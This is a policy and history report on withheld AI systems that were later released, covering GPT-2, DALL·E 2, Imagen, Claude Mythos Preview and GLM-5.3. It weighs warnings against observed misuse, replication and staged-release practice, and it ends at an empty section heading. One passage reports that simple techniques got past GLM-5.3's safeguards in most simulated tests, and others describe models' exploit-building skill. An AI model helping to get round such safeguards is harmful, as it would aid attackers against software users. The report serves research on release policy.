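# What happens to perceived risk and capability when a withheld AI system is released

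## What it means to withhold an AI system and release it later

AI developers sometimes announce a system, describe what it can do, and decline to release it because of the harm people might do with it. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a program that continues any text a user gives it. Developers of image and voice generators did the same from 2022 on, as did Anthropic in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at breaking into software. Weeks or months later, the public got the system itself, a safer related system, or a rough equivalent from a competitor, and anyone who had read the warning could compare it with what followed. Researchers who did so had reason to revise their beliefs about the system, the danger, and the people who had warned of it. Judging whether their revisions were sensible requires distinguishing between several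 meanings of "released" and "dangerous".

### Ways of holding a system back

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. Anyone with the file and the necessary hardware can run the model. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and let outsiders send requests through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which other programs can use automatically. It can also publish the file, in which case the model has open weights. Some companies do both. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) notes that Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a website and as a direct download.

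Most of a developer's control over a released system depends on whether it hosts the system itself or lets people download it. On its own servers, it can monitor requests, filter answers and close accounts. It can do none of this once people run copies on their own machines, where they can also remove the content filters, as Solaiman (2023) points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. The paper describes six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted on a website, available by API, downloadable, and fully open, where the developer publishes everything, including the training data. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit but harder to control.

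A withheld system is one that a developer has announced but will not yet release generally because it fears the system could cause harm. This definition excludes the many models that companies keep private for commercial reasons, and those that nobody outside the company has heard of.

Staged release means delaying full release by making a system available in steps. A May 2019 update to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) defined it as the gradual release of a family of models over time. OpenAI released GPT-2 in increasing sizes, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion nine months after the announcement. Release can also be staged by audience or by component. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes giving a model to auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a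 system to find its weaknesses) before the public gets it. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing the research papers first, then an API, and the weights last. Each approach is meant to allow more time before full release. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI wanted time to test GPT-2 for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to such models.

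Restricted access means that only organisations or people approved by the developer may use the system. Through *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation access to Mythos Preview, along with over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The general idea is called structured access, in which the developer offers a capability through an interface where it can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke permission. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits structured access to the researcher Toby Shevlane.

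Solaiman notes, though, that people can get around access restrictions by sharing passwords or screens, or by copying the weights. Stability AI meant to release Stable Diffusion in stages, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version opened. It also matters who picks the approved users, because for a while they are the only outsiders who can check the developer's claims. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral "staged release board" pick them, partly so that auditors need not fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results.

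### The system that comes out

With GPT-2, OpenAI withheld and later released the same system, publishing the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter model it had described in February. The model was no safer than before, but other groups had released larger language models since August, and OpenAI had built a detector that caught about 95% of the model's output.

By contrast, Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public at all, InfoQ (2026) reported in April. It instead released Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, on 9 June (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to limit harmful use, and Fable 5 came with new ones. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and hand them to an older, less capable model,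 Claude Opus 4.8. On the same day, approved users got Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

The weights, the safeguards and the permitted users had all changed since April. The release date is also a little unclear. According to the deeplearning.ai article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, later in June the US government limited both new models to citizens and Anthropic suspended Fable 5. Anthropic afterwards brought both models back.

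If Fable 5 does little damage with its classifiers running, that is weak evidence about what would have happened if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on open sale in April, which is what the warning was about. An open equivalent, meaning an open-weight model from another developer that roughly matches the withheld one, is a better test because its users can remove whatever safeguards it has.

For Mythos Preview, the leading candidate is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) treat it as the arrival of the capability that Anthropic had held back. They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had predicted such a model.

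How close the match is depends on the task. A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone can use to make the software do something its owner did not permit. An exploit is the working code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. An attacker needs both, and Epoch AI, a research group, treats finding vulnerabilities and building exploits as separate capabilities. Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen, put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them, with 54.4% against 78.0% on a test called ExploitBench. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months before its August announcement, when Mythos Preview had not yet appeared. Calling GLM-5.3 "equivalent" is therefore generous if the fear was about exploits, and Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026),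 in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, list exploit building as one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting access.

### Two claims in one warning

A warning about a withheld system contains two claims that can be true or false independently. The capability claim is about what the system can do, such as write news stories that people believe or find flaws in a web browser. The harm claim is about what damage people will do with the system, and how soon.

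Testers can settle a capability claim in a laboratory if the developer gives them access to the model. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. They acknowledged that readers could not check much of this, because over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Instead, they published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, so that readers can later confirm that Anthropic had them in April. The UK's AI Security Institute did get access, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a step up over earlier models.

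A laboratory cannot settle a harm claim in the same way, because the harm happens only if somebody wants to cause it, has the skill, prefers this tool to whatever they already use, and finds a target whose defences fail.

OpenAI's claim about GPT-2's capability held up, but its expectation of early harm did not, at least for less skilled attackers. OpenAI said that the model produced text close to human quality, and feared that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. By the time of the full release, people surveyed by researchers at Cornell University had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had done so. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes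 the threat from less skilled attackers as "not as immediate as we previously thought".

That verdict is possible only because the fear came with a timeframe, though a vague one. In February 2019, OpenAI gave no date for the harms it feared. Carlini and colleagues were a bit more definite about Mythos Preview. They wrote that attackers might gain in the short term, that defenders would gain in the long term, and that the "transitional period may be tumultuous", but they did not say how long the transition would last. A claim of harm without a deadline can never quite be disproved, since its proponents can always say the harm is still coming.

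### Three beliefs, held by different people

Recalibration means revising three beliefs after a system is released: what it can do, how dangerous it is, and how much to trust the next warning from the same source. These beliefs can change in different ways. Someone who read OpenAI's results in late 2019 could reasonably have come away more impressed by GPT-2, less afraid of it, and unsure how much to trust OpenAI. The company had described its model fairly but misjudged how soon low-skilled people would abuse it, and had then reported its own mistake.

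Trust has wider effects than the other beliefs because it carries over to systems unrelated to the one in the warning. In research on hazard warnings, the false-alarm effect is a weaker response to later warnings after the events predicted by earlier ones failed to occur. Something similar may have happened in April 2026, when, according to InfoQ, people on a Reddit thread asked whether the alarm about Mythos was hype and brought up GPT-2. A Reddit thread does not show what researchers think.

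The researchers belong to four communities. Machine-learning researchers build and replicate models, security researchers look for flaws and watch attackers, safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm, and policy researchers advise on rules. They see different evidence, and even researchers in the same field start with different views. Solaiman cites a survey in which only about half of natural language processing researchers thought that professionals are ethically responsible for misuse of what they release.

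### What a quiet period can mean

If months pass after a release and nobody reports much damage, the warning may have been wrong. It may also have been right, and the delay and the defences may have prevented most of the harm. Or the harm may be still to come, or already happening unnoticed.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues had grounds for all three with GPT-2. They concluded that low-skilled attackers were a more distant threat than they had thought, which counts against the original warning. They also hoped that nine months had given researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to grow more suspicious of what it reads. They warned that their monitoring of public forums, where amateurs talk, could not rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminals.

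The second explanation is the most flattering to a developer, so it deserves checking. Delaying GPT-2's release could protect people only while the model was hard to copy. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had replicated it for about $50,000 of computing. The students published their weights before OpenAI did. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. The case for Mythos Preview looks stronger, since Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model. But the value of that head start depends on how much patching followed. In April, by Carlini and colleagues' count, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found by then.

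Harm can go undetected in cybersecurity too, although the field keeps better records than most. The CVE catalogue is a public list of known software vulnerabilities, and a known exploited vulnerability is one that has been confirmed as used in a real attack. An undetected break-in adds to neither count, and an entry need not record whether an AI system helped the attacker.

Each explanation calls for a different response to the next warning, but all three are consistent with an absence of visible harm after release. Distinguishing them requires evidence about whether defenders repaired the flaws they found, whether attackers tried and gave up, and what happened once an open equivalent was in circulation. If there is still no visible harm after an open equivalent is circulating, the developer's safeguards cannot be the reason, though repairs might be.

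### The cases

The table lists the main cases with a clear release history. Solaiman is the source for the release of the three image generators, and the fears in those rows are ones she lists for generative systems in general, not the developers' own statements. GLM-5.3 has its own row because Z.ai also held it back. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company was delaying the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai spent the time on safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and then published the weights.

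| System | Date withheld | Stated fear | What came out, and when | First open equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters (OpenAI) | 14 February 2019 | Misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing | Smaller versions in February, May and August 2019; the full model, with open weights, nine months after the announcement | OpenGPT-2, between OpenAI's August release and its final one |
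| Imagen (Google) | 2022 | Deepfakes, disinformation, illegal or disturbing images | Nothing by early 2023 | Stable Diffusion, 2022 (a rough match) |
| DALL·E 2 (OpenAI) | 2022 | Deepfakes, disinformation, illegal or disturbing images | A hosted service, then an API seven months later | Stable Diffusion, 2022 (a rough match) |
| Stable Diffusion (Stability AI) | 2022, weights only | Deepfakes, disinformation, illegal or disturbing images | A hosted version; the weights leaked 12 days later | The model itself |
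| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026 | Attackers exploiting software flaws before defenders can fix them | A different model, Fable 5, with safeguards, on 9 June 2026; Mythos 5 for approved users the same day | GLM-5.3, August 2026 (weaker at exploits) |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August 2026, weights only | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Open weights about two weeks later | The model itself |

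Case reports can show what a developer warned of, released and observed, and in what order. Experiments can test whether machine-written text convinces readers. Capability tests can show what a system can do under set conditions, while records of attacks can show the harm that somebody detected and reported. Dated statements and forecasts can show whether and when researchers changed their minds. Research on false alarms can show how people have responded to other warnings when the predicted harm did not occur.

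## Case report: GPT-2, 2019

GPT-2 has been public longer than any other withheld system, so it is the natural case for comparing a warning with what people went on to do. OpenAI gave its reasons at each of the four releases. Its later reports on misuse run to October 2026, but they concern newer and much better models, so they are only indirect evidence about the 2019 warning.

### Four releases in nine months

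OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To keep quality up, it used only pages linked in Reddit posts with an approval score ("karma") of at least three. The finished model could continue an opening line for a page or more. In the February announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-2 produced a reasonable passage only about half the time on common topics such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and did worse on technical subjects. It also acknowledged that the model sometimes described fires burning under water, and that the company had chosen the published samples by hand.

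OpenAI's fears were mainly about quantity and cost. People could already write fake news and spam, but a language model might let them do it far more cheaply. The company gave the example of product reviews: after further training on Amazon's, GPT-2 could write new ones to order, with a chosen star rating and category. On 14 February it therefore published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and kept back the full model's weights, the training code and the training data. (OpenAI first counted this model at 117 million parameters and the next one at 345 million. It later corrected the figures to 124 and 355 million.)

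OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what such systems might do. It promised to return to the subject in six months, but set no date for releasing the full model and no test that would trigger a release.

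In May, OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter version. It judged that this model carried more risk than the small one but substantially less than the full one, and that many other groups could already train something as good. It had also considered how easily different users could generate coherent text with each size, how much work a human still had to do, and whether anyone was misusing the small model. OpenAI gave the two largest versions to partners in AI and security research. Everyone else got a dataset of outputs, with about 250,000 samples for each model and setting, so that they could study machine-written text without the weights.

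OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model in August. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use and several good uses, including code completion, grammar help and question answering for medical assistance. The company concluded that release would do more good than harm. But OpenAI wrote in its own post that its partners had found readers believed GPT-2's articles nearly as often as real ones, which made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". It still planned to publish the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the new release changed its mind.

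OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. It wrote that readers had found the model's text only slightly more credible than text from the 774-million-parameter version, which made the company more inclined to release it. It also hoped the weights would help people build detectors for generated text. Larger models were already public, so withholding GPT-2 offered little protection, but OpenAI had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

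The argument from credibility has a weakness that applies to staged release generally. OpenAI compared the full model with the version it published in August, not the one it published in February. If a developer only has to show that each model is little riskier than the last, it can go from a weak model to a strong one without ever justifying the total increase in risk. A developer can prevent this by collecting good evidence at each stage of how people are using the previous model.

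### How OpenAI looked for misuse

The main record of that evidence is the staged-release report by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues. They sorted possible attackers by skill and resources, from amateurs to state-backed groups, and monitored public forums where amateurs might discuss their plans. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but the discussion had died down by the May release, and those involved showed little understanding of machine learning. They attribute this interest to press coverage of the February announcement, which suggests that the warning attracted some would-be abusers.

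By November, OpenAI had still seen no code or instructions for misusing GPT-2, and no actual instances.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of OpenAI's partners, studied what an attacker could do with GPT-2. They trained it further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and the resulting models wrote propaganda for each position. This showed that extremists could use the model, but it provided no evidence that any had.

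Other partners worked on detection, with discouraging results. A platform that screens posts automatically needs very few false positives, because most posts are genuine. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing would flag 10,000 of every million genuine posts. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. The detector it published in November had accuracy in the same range, and OpenAI acknowledged that publishing it would help people evade it.

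OpenAI had no reliable way to recognise GPT-2's output in real-world use, and it could not see what people did with the model after downloading it. It was left mainly with monitoring forum posts, where a competent spammer would have no reason to discuss using the model.

How reassuring it was that OpenAI found no misuse depends on how likely its monitoring was to catch it. Suppose a reader in February 2019 thought there was a 50% chance that somebody would misuse GPT-2 within nine months. If the monitoring had a one-in-five chance of catching misuse, the reader should lower that estimate to about 44%. If it had a nine-in-ten chance, the estimate should fall to 9%. These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody measured the real chance of detection. But OpenAI was least likely to notice skilled attackers, so its November finding was decent evidence against a wave of clumsy, public abuse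 and weak evidence against anything quieter.

### Rebuilding the model

OpenAI had expected others to reproduce GPT-2, and the first serious public attempt came within four months. Connor Leahy, a student, used free computing from a Google research programme. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) he described training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about a week, on a machine more powerful than OpenAI's. On 6 June he published an essay announcing that he would release the weights on 1 July and inviting readers to talk him out of it.

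He spent an hour with three OpenAI staff, which gave him a lot to think about but did not change his decision. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group, and on 13 June he announced that he would not release the model. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2, but he changed his mind because of the precedent. He reasoned that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that by then researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns.

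By then Leahy also knew that his copy was poor. *Addendum* (2019) compares the two models on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and his model 43.79. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model 109.47. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the small version OpenAI had already published, though he thought somebody could use it as a shortcut to a better model.

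Leahy's decision to withhold his model is good evidence about norms, because he sincerely changed his mind and did so in public. It is poor evidence about danger, because releasing the model would have made little difference. His failure to reproduce GPT-2 also gave some support to OpenAI's strategy. He had enough hardware and his code followed the paper closely, but his model still fell far short because small choices in training matter a great deal and OpenAI had not published all of its own.

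That support lasted only until August, when Gokaslan and Cohen at Brown University rebuilt the full-size model with two senior colleagues. They took the code for Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, changed the training objective to match GPT-2's, and kept most of the settings. They reported perplexities close to GPT-2's on most datasets. Google had provided their computing too, so the $50,000 price was little obstacle for a student with access to the right programme. The group also wrote that they had tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers and failed, in contrast to Leahy's experience.

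They argued for publishing on the grounds that many others could do the same, and that large language models were the best available tool for spotting machine-written text, so defenders needed the weights at least as much as attackers did. OpenAI had just pointed out that nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, and took this as a sign that coordination could work. That stopped being true before the end of the month, and from then on the final stage of the delay mostly kept OpenAI's own copy out of circulation.

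Withholding the model may even have encouraged the copies. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, suspected in *Import AI 375* (2024) that fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong. The Brown project fits this account. The students also built OpenWebText, a substitute for the training data OpenAI had kept private. Four years later, people were downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

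Clark's other examples are less convincing. He lists Grover among the systems that the decision provoked, but Grover's developers withheld their largest versions, and OpenAI counted the developers among the groups that had adopted its approach.

### What other researchers objected to

Machine-learning researchers were used to publishing their code and models, and expected others to do the same. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, which includes GPT-2 as a case study, describes open sharing as routine in the field. OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model broke with that custom, and people reacted to the break as much as to the model.

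Some dismissed the announcement as a publicity stunt. MIT Technology Review quoted a milder criticism from Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who applauded the attempt at a careful release but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". Clark replied that researchers would one day need past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. Neither side could prove much about motives. OpenAI published findings that made its original fear look premature, which a company interested only in attention had little reason to do. Whatever the motive, the fanfare did harm if press coverage brought GPT-2 to the attention of the amateurs on those forums.

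Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient and a researcher at Stanford, made a more practical complaint, about reproducibility, in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He thought people would trust OpenAI's results because of its record of openness, but that less honest groups could use the same excuse to avoid scrutiny. He worried that if other laboratories followed OpenAI's example, the field would lose the openness that had let it move so quickly. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI responded by sharing the full model with selected partners and publishing samples of its output. This helped researchers who studied detection, but OpenAI still decided who could examine its claims.

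The third complaint was exaggeration. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that restricting access is the only protection against a bomb, but that a deceptive tool loses most of its power once people know about it, so the best protection is to publicize it. He also thought GPT-2 was weaker than it looked. In OpenAI's showpiece, a story about English-speaking unicorns, the animals have a single horn in one sentence and four in the next, and the strange prompt makes such slips harder to notice. He thought none of the samples were good enough for a malicious person to use directly.

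Zhang soon corrected part of this argument, after Alec Radford of OpenAI told him that he had linked to the wrong page of unselected outputs. Zhang acknowledged that the right ones were much closer in quality to the hand-picked stories. The magazine also ran a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that the comparison with Photoshop fails because fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so heavily on social media to learn what is true.

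Zhang probably underestimated the model's capability, given how many readers later found its text credible, but he judged the immediate danger more accurately than OpenAI did. The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Both wanted the public to become more sceptical of what it read, and Zhang accepted that a short delay could be sensible for a deceptive technology. He asked OpenAI to commit to a release date, but it never did.

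Fast.ai, a teaching and research group, published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) the day after the announcement. The essay makes a case for release on the grounds that the increase in scale was modest, but its writer did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have published. Six months later, Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, took a similar middle position, telling MIT Technology Review that the staged release had achieved little because the work was easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

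For a few months, other developers also held back their models. Besides the Grover team, OpenAI cited Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, which withheld the large version of a conversational system it had built on GPT-2. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator HAIM, and justified the size by citing what OpenAI and the Grover team had already made public. Salesforce also deliberated over release but did not delay it. In September it published the weights of CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2, along with a code of conduct for users. Meanwhile, Nvidia had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters. The developers who held back did so voluntarily, and one company's decision to publish was enough to end the effect of everyone else's restraint.

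### What people did with later text generators

OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and released it in June 2020 through an API, which let the company see what customers asked for. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, and that the misuse was often of a kind it had not expected or had expected to be less common. Its rules and monitoring had focused on political disinformation, but users were promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

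OpenAI had also expected long texts to be a problem, because earlier influence campaigns had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand, so it capped the length of GPT-3's output. A pilot study then found that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and the company came to think that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the greater risk.

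In this account, OpenAI is describing its own customers, and it gives no breakdown of the cases. The account also covers only people who took the risk of using a service they knew OpenAI could monitor. A government with a serious disinformation programme might have gone elsewhere. Even so, the account is better evidence than the 2019 forum monitoring, because OpenAI was looking at actual use.

OpenAI still considered influence campaigns a risk after it released GPT-2. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), which it produced with researchers at Georgetown and Stanford, predicted that propagandists would find language models useful as the models became easier to use, more reliable and cheaper to run. In early 2024 the company began publishing regular reports on the accounts it had banned. All four abuses it had listed in February 2019 appear in these reports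 in some form.

Fraud is the clearest example. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging than usual and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. One group ran "pig butchering" schemes, in which the scammer befriends the victim before taking their money. OpenAI's earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025), describes comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines and a fake-job scam likely run from Cambodia.

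Faked social media posts are also common in the reports. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network that created fake personas of American residents and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer to keep criticising the United States. Its operators also used ChatGPT to write code to automate logins and format lists of usernames, routine work that nobody had worried about in 2019. Bans do not always end such efforts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) lists an influence operation called "Stop News" as a repeat offender.

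Misleading news and impersonation took longer to appear in a form close to the original warning. In August 2026 OpenAI described a campaign that it traced to Russia. The campaign had built a website of copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. Its audiences were apparently small.

Two further operations came to light that October. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the Iranian one invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published under their names. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) said that about a dozen outlets ran them. The operators also used AI to write comments on social media, but these seem to have attracted little attention. So the short posts that OpenAI had come to worry about had less effect here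 than articles in real publications, although the articles' success depended on editors accepting them as well as on who or what wrote them.

The Russian operation ran a front organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and it was the first OpenAI had disrupted at that level. Antoniuk reported that some of the operation's claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

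ChatGPT's part in this operation was too limited to show that the fear of 2019 had come true. The operators used it to forge leaked documents, but much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently had no idea that they were working for Russians. The operators mainly asked ChatGPT for help with reports to their superiors, which Huo (2026) also emphasized in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. Outsiders know about the operation partly because of those reports, and staff writing to their bosses have good reason to exaggerate their success.

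The earlier cases show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reports that groups that misuse AI typically combine it with ordinary tools like websites and social media accounts, and may use several companies' models in one operation. Combining tools makes it hard to work out how much harm the AI added. When a group uses several companies' models, OpenAI sees only part of the operation, and it sees nothing that people do with open-weight models on their own machines.

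### How much of this belongs to GPT-2

None of the misuse in the reports since 2022 involved GPT-2, but those reports cover GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI hosts, so they could hardly have recorded any. The evidence on GPT-2 itself comes from weak monitoring in 2019 and the recollections of people who were there. Clark wrote in 2024 that every abuse on the February list had happened, but "mostly" with much better systems that came out far later, so GPT-2 may have produced some spam or fake reviews that nobody traced to it. It is unlikely to have caused large harms that everyone missed, because its text often went wrong and the people discussing its misuse seemed to know little.

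Clark thought OpenAI made the mistake because it had imagined an evil version of itself. It asked what a skilled and well-funded group would do with GPT-2, when few such groups existed. Abuse became common only when companies put language models behind simple interfaces, such as ChatGPT's, that anyone could use. He also thought the most disruptive use so far was mass-producing low-grade text to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed.

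If Clark is right, most would-be abusers were held back by something other than lack of access to the weights, which OpenAI withheld for nine months. GPT-2's weights were public for years before the abuses became common, and that happened when OpenAI and its competitors launched products. Clark also doubts that anyone could have held the technology back for long. He estimated that a model that cost perhaps $100,000 to train in 2019 would cost about $500 five years later.

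As a statement about GPT-2 in 2019, the February warning was premature. But OpenAI was also writing about "systems like GPT-2" and large language models in general, and for those it named the right abuses several years early. Clark thinks the warning also overstated how severe the abuses would be, since the harms he had seen by 2024 were smaller than he had feared. The Russian and Iranian operations came after he wrote that. They make the original fear only slightly more credible, because people did most of the work in the Russian one.

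The case is even weaker evidence on whether the delay helped. OpenAI hoped the delay would give others time to prepare, and researchers did use the time to study detection and publication norms. But no laboratory released a comparable model in full in February 2019, so there is nothing to compare the staged release with. A quick release might have led to more spam that spring, to fewer people copying the model to prove they could, or to no visible difference. GPT-2's limitations would have protected the public in any of those cases, but a developer with a more capable model cannot count on similar limitations.

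## Case report: image and voice generators

Image generators are a good test of whether systems withheld as dangerous turn out to be fairly harmless, as GPT-2 did. OpenAI and Google withheld theirs in 2022, and an open equivalent appeared within months. One resulting harm is AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, of which a watchdog now counts thousands a year. Most of the evidence links this harm to downloadable models, not to the ones OpenAI and Google withheld.

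### How OpenAI opened DALL·E 2

DALL·E 2 makes pictures from written descriptions. In February 2022 OpenAI asked 23 outside researchers to look for its flaws, and one of their main suggestions was to let only trusted people use it at first, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI agreed and began with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. About 400 people had access when Vox wrote about it that spring.

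According to its *DALL·E 2* page, OpenAI wanted to prevent the model from producing violent, hateful and adult images, and realistic faces of real people. Its rules also banned political content. OpenAI removed the most explicit pictures from the training data so that the model would learn less about such things. Vox reported that, as a side effect, this filtering made the model draw fewer women of any kind.

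OpenAI also saw a risk in the announcement itself. In a document that Vox quoted, it warned that a harmless preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies".

OpenAI found few violations among early users of DALL·E 2. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported in May that users had made over 3 million images. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and its reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations, or fewer than 15 in every 100,000 images downloaded or shared. But OpenAI had chosen many of these users, they could lose their accounts for breaking the rules, and the figure leaves out any violation that OpenAI failed to notice. It shows that a trusted group mostly behaved well, but it is a weak guide to how the public would behave.

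OpenAI then widened access quickly. On 20 July it began inviting a million people from the waiting list (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). When it dropped the list on 28 September, it reported that more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day (*DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022). On 3 November it began letting developers build the model into their own products and reported more than 3 million users (*DALL·E API now available in public beta*, 2022).

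OpenAI credited the September opening to stronger filters and better ways of detecting misuse. Competition may have mattered too, since others had caught up by then. In the spring, Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, had told Vox that some of the company's researchers were excited to release DALL·E 2 because others were catching up.

### Why Google held back Imagen

Google Research reported in *Imagen* that people comparing pictures side by side preferred those from its Imagen model to those from DALL·E 2. It did not release the code or a public demonstration.

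Imagen's developers gave misuse as one reason for withholding it, but they wrote more about what the model might produce in ordinary use. They had trained it partly on LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions from the web that they knew contained pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In early tests, Imagen tended to generate people with lighter skin and to match jobs to Western gender stereotypes. Its pictures of people were also worse than its other pictures.

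Google first gave the public very limited access to the model. 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos* (2022) described two planned demonstrations, one for imagining a city and one a monster. Gizmodo identified the model behind them as Imagen. In 2023 Google put Imagen into some of its products and offered it to businesses through an API.

Google added a successor, Imagen 2, to its chatbot Bard in early 2024. According to Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*, the model came with limits on violent and sexual images, filters against pictures of named people, and an invisible watermark. As with Mythos Preview, the general public got a different model with new safeguards.

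Gemini's image generator still went wrong in an area Google had worried about. Three weeks after launch, Google stopped it from making pictures of people. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, admitted that some of the results were "inaccurate or even offensive". Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, and it did so even in historical scenes where that made no sense. The 2022 warning about pictures of people looks fair in hindsight, although the damage was mostly to Google's reputation.

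### The open equivalent

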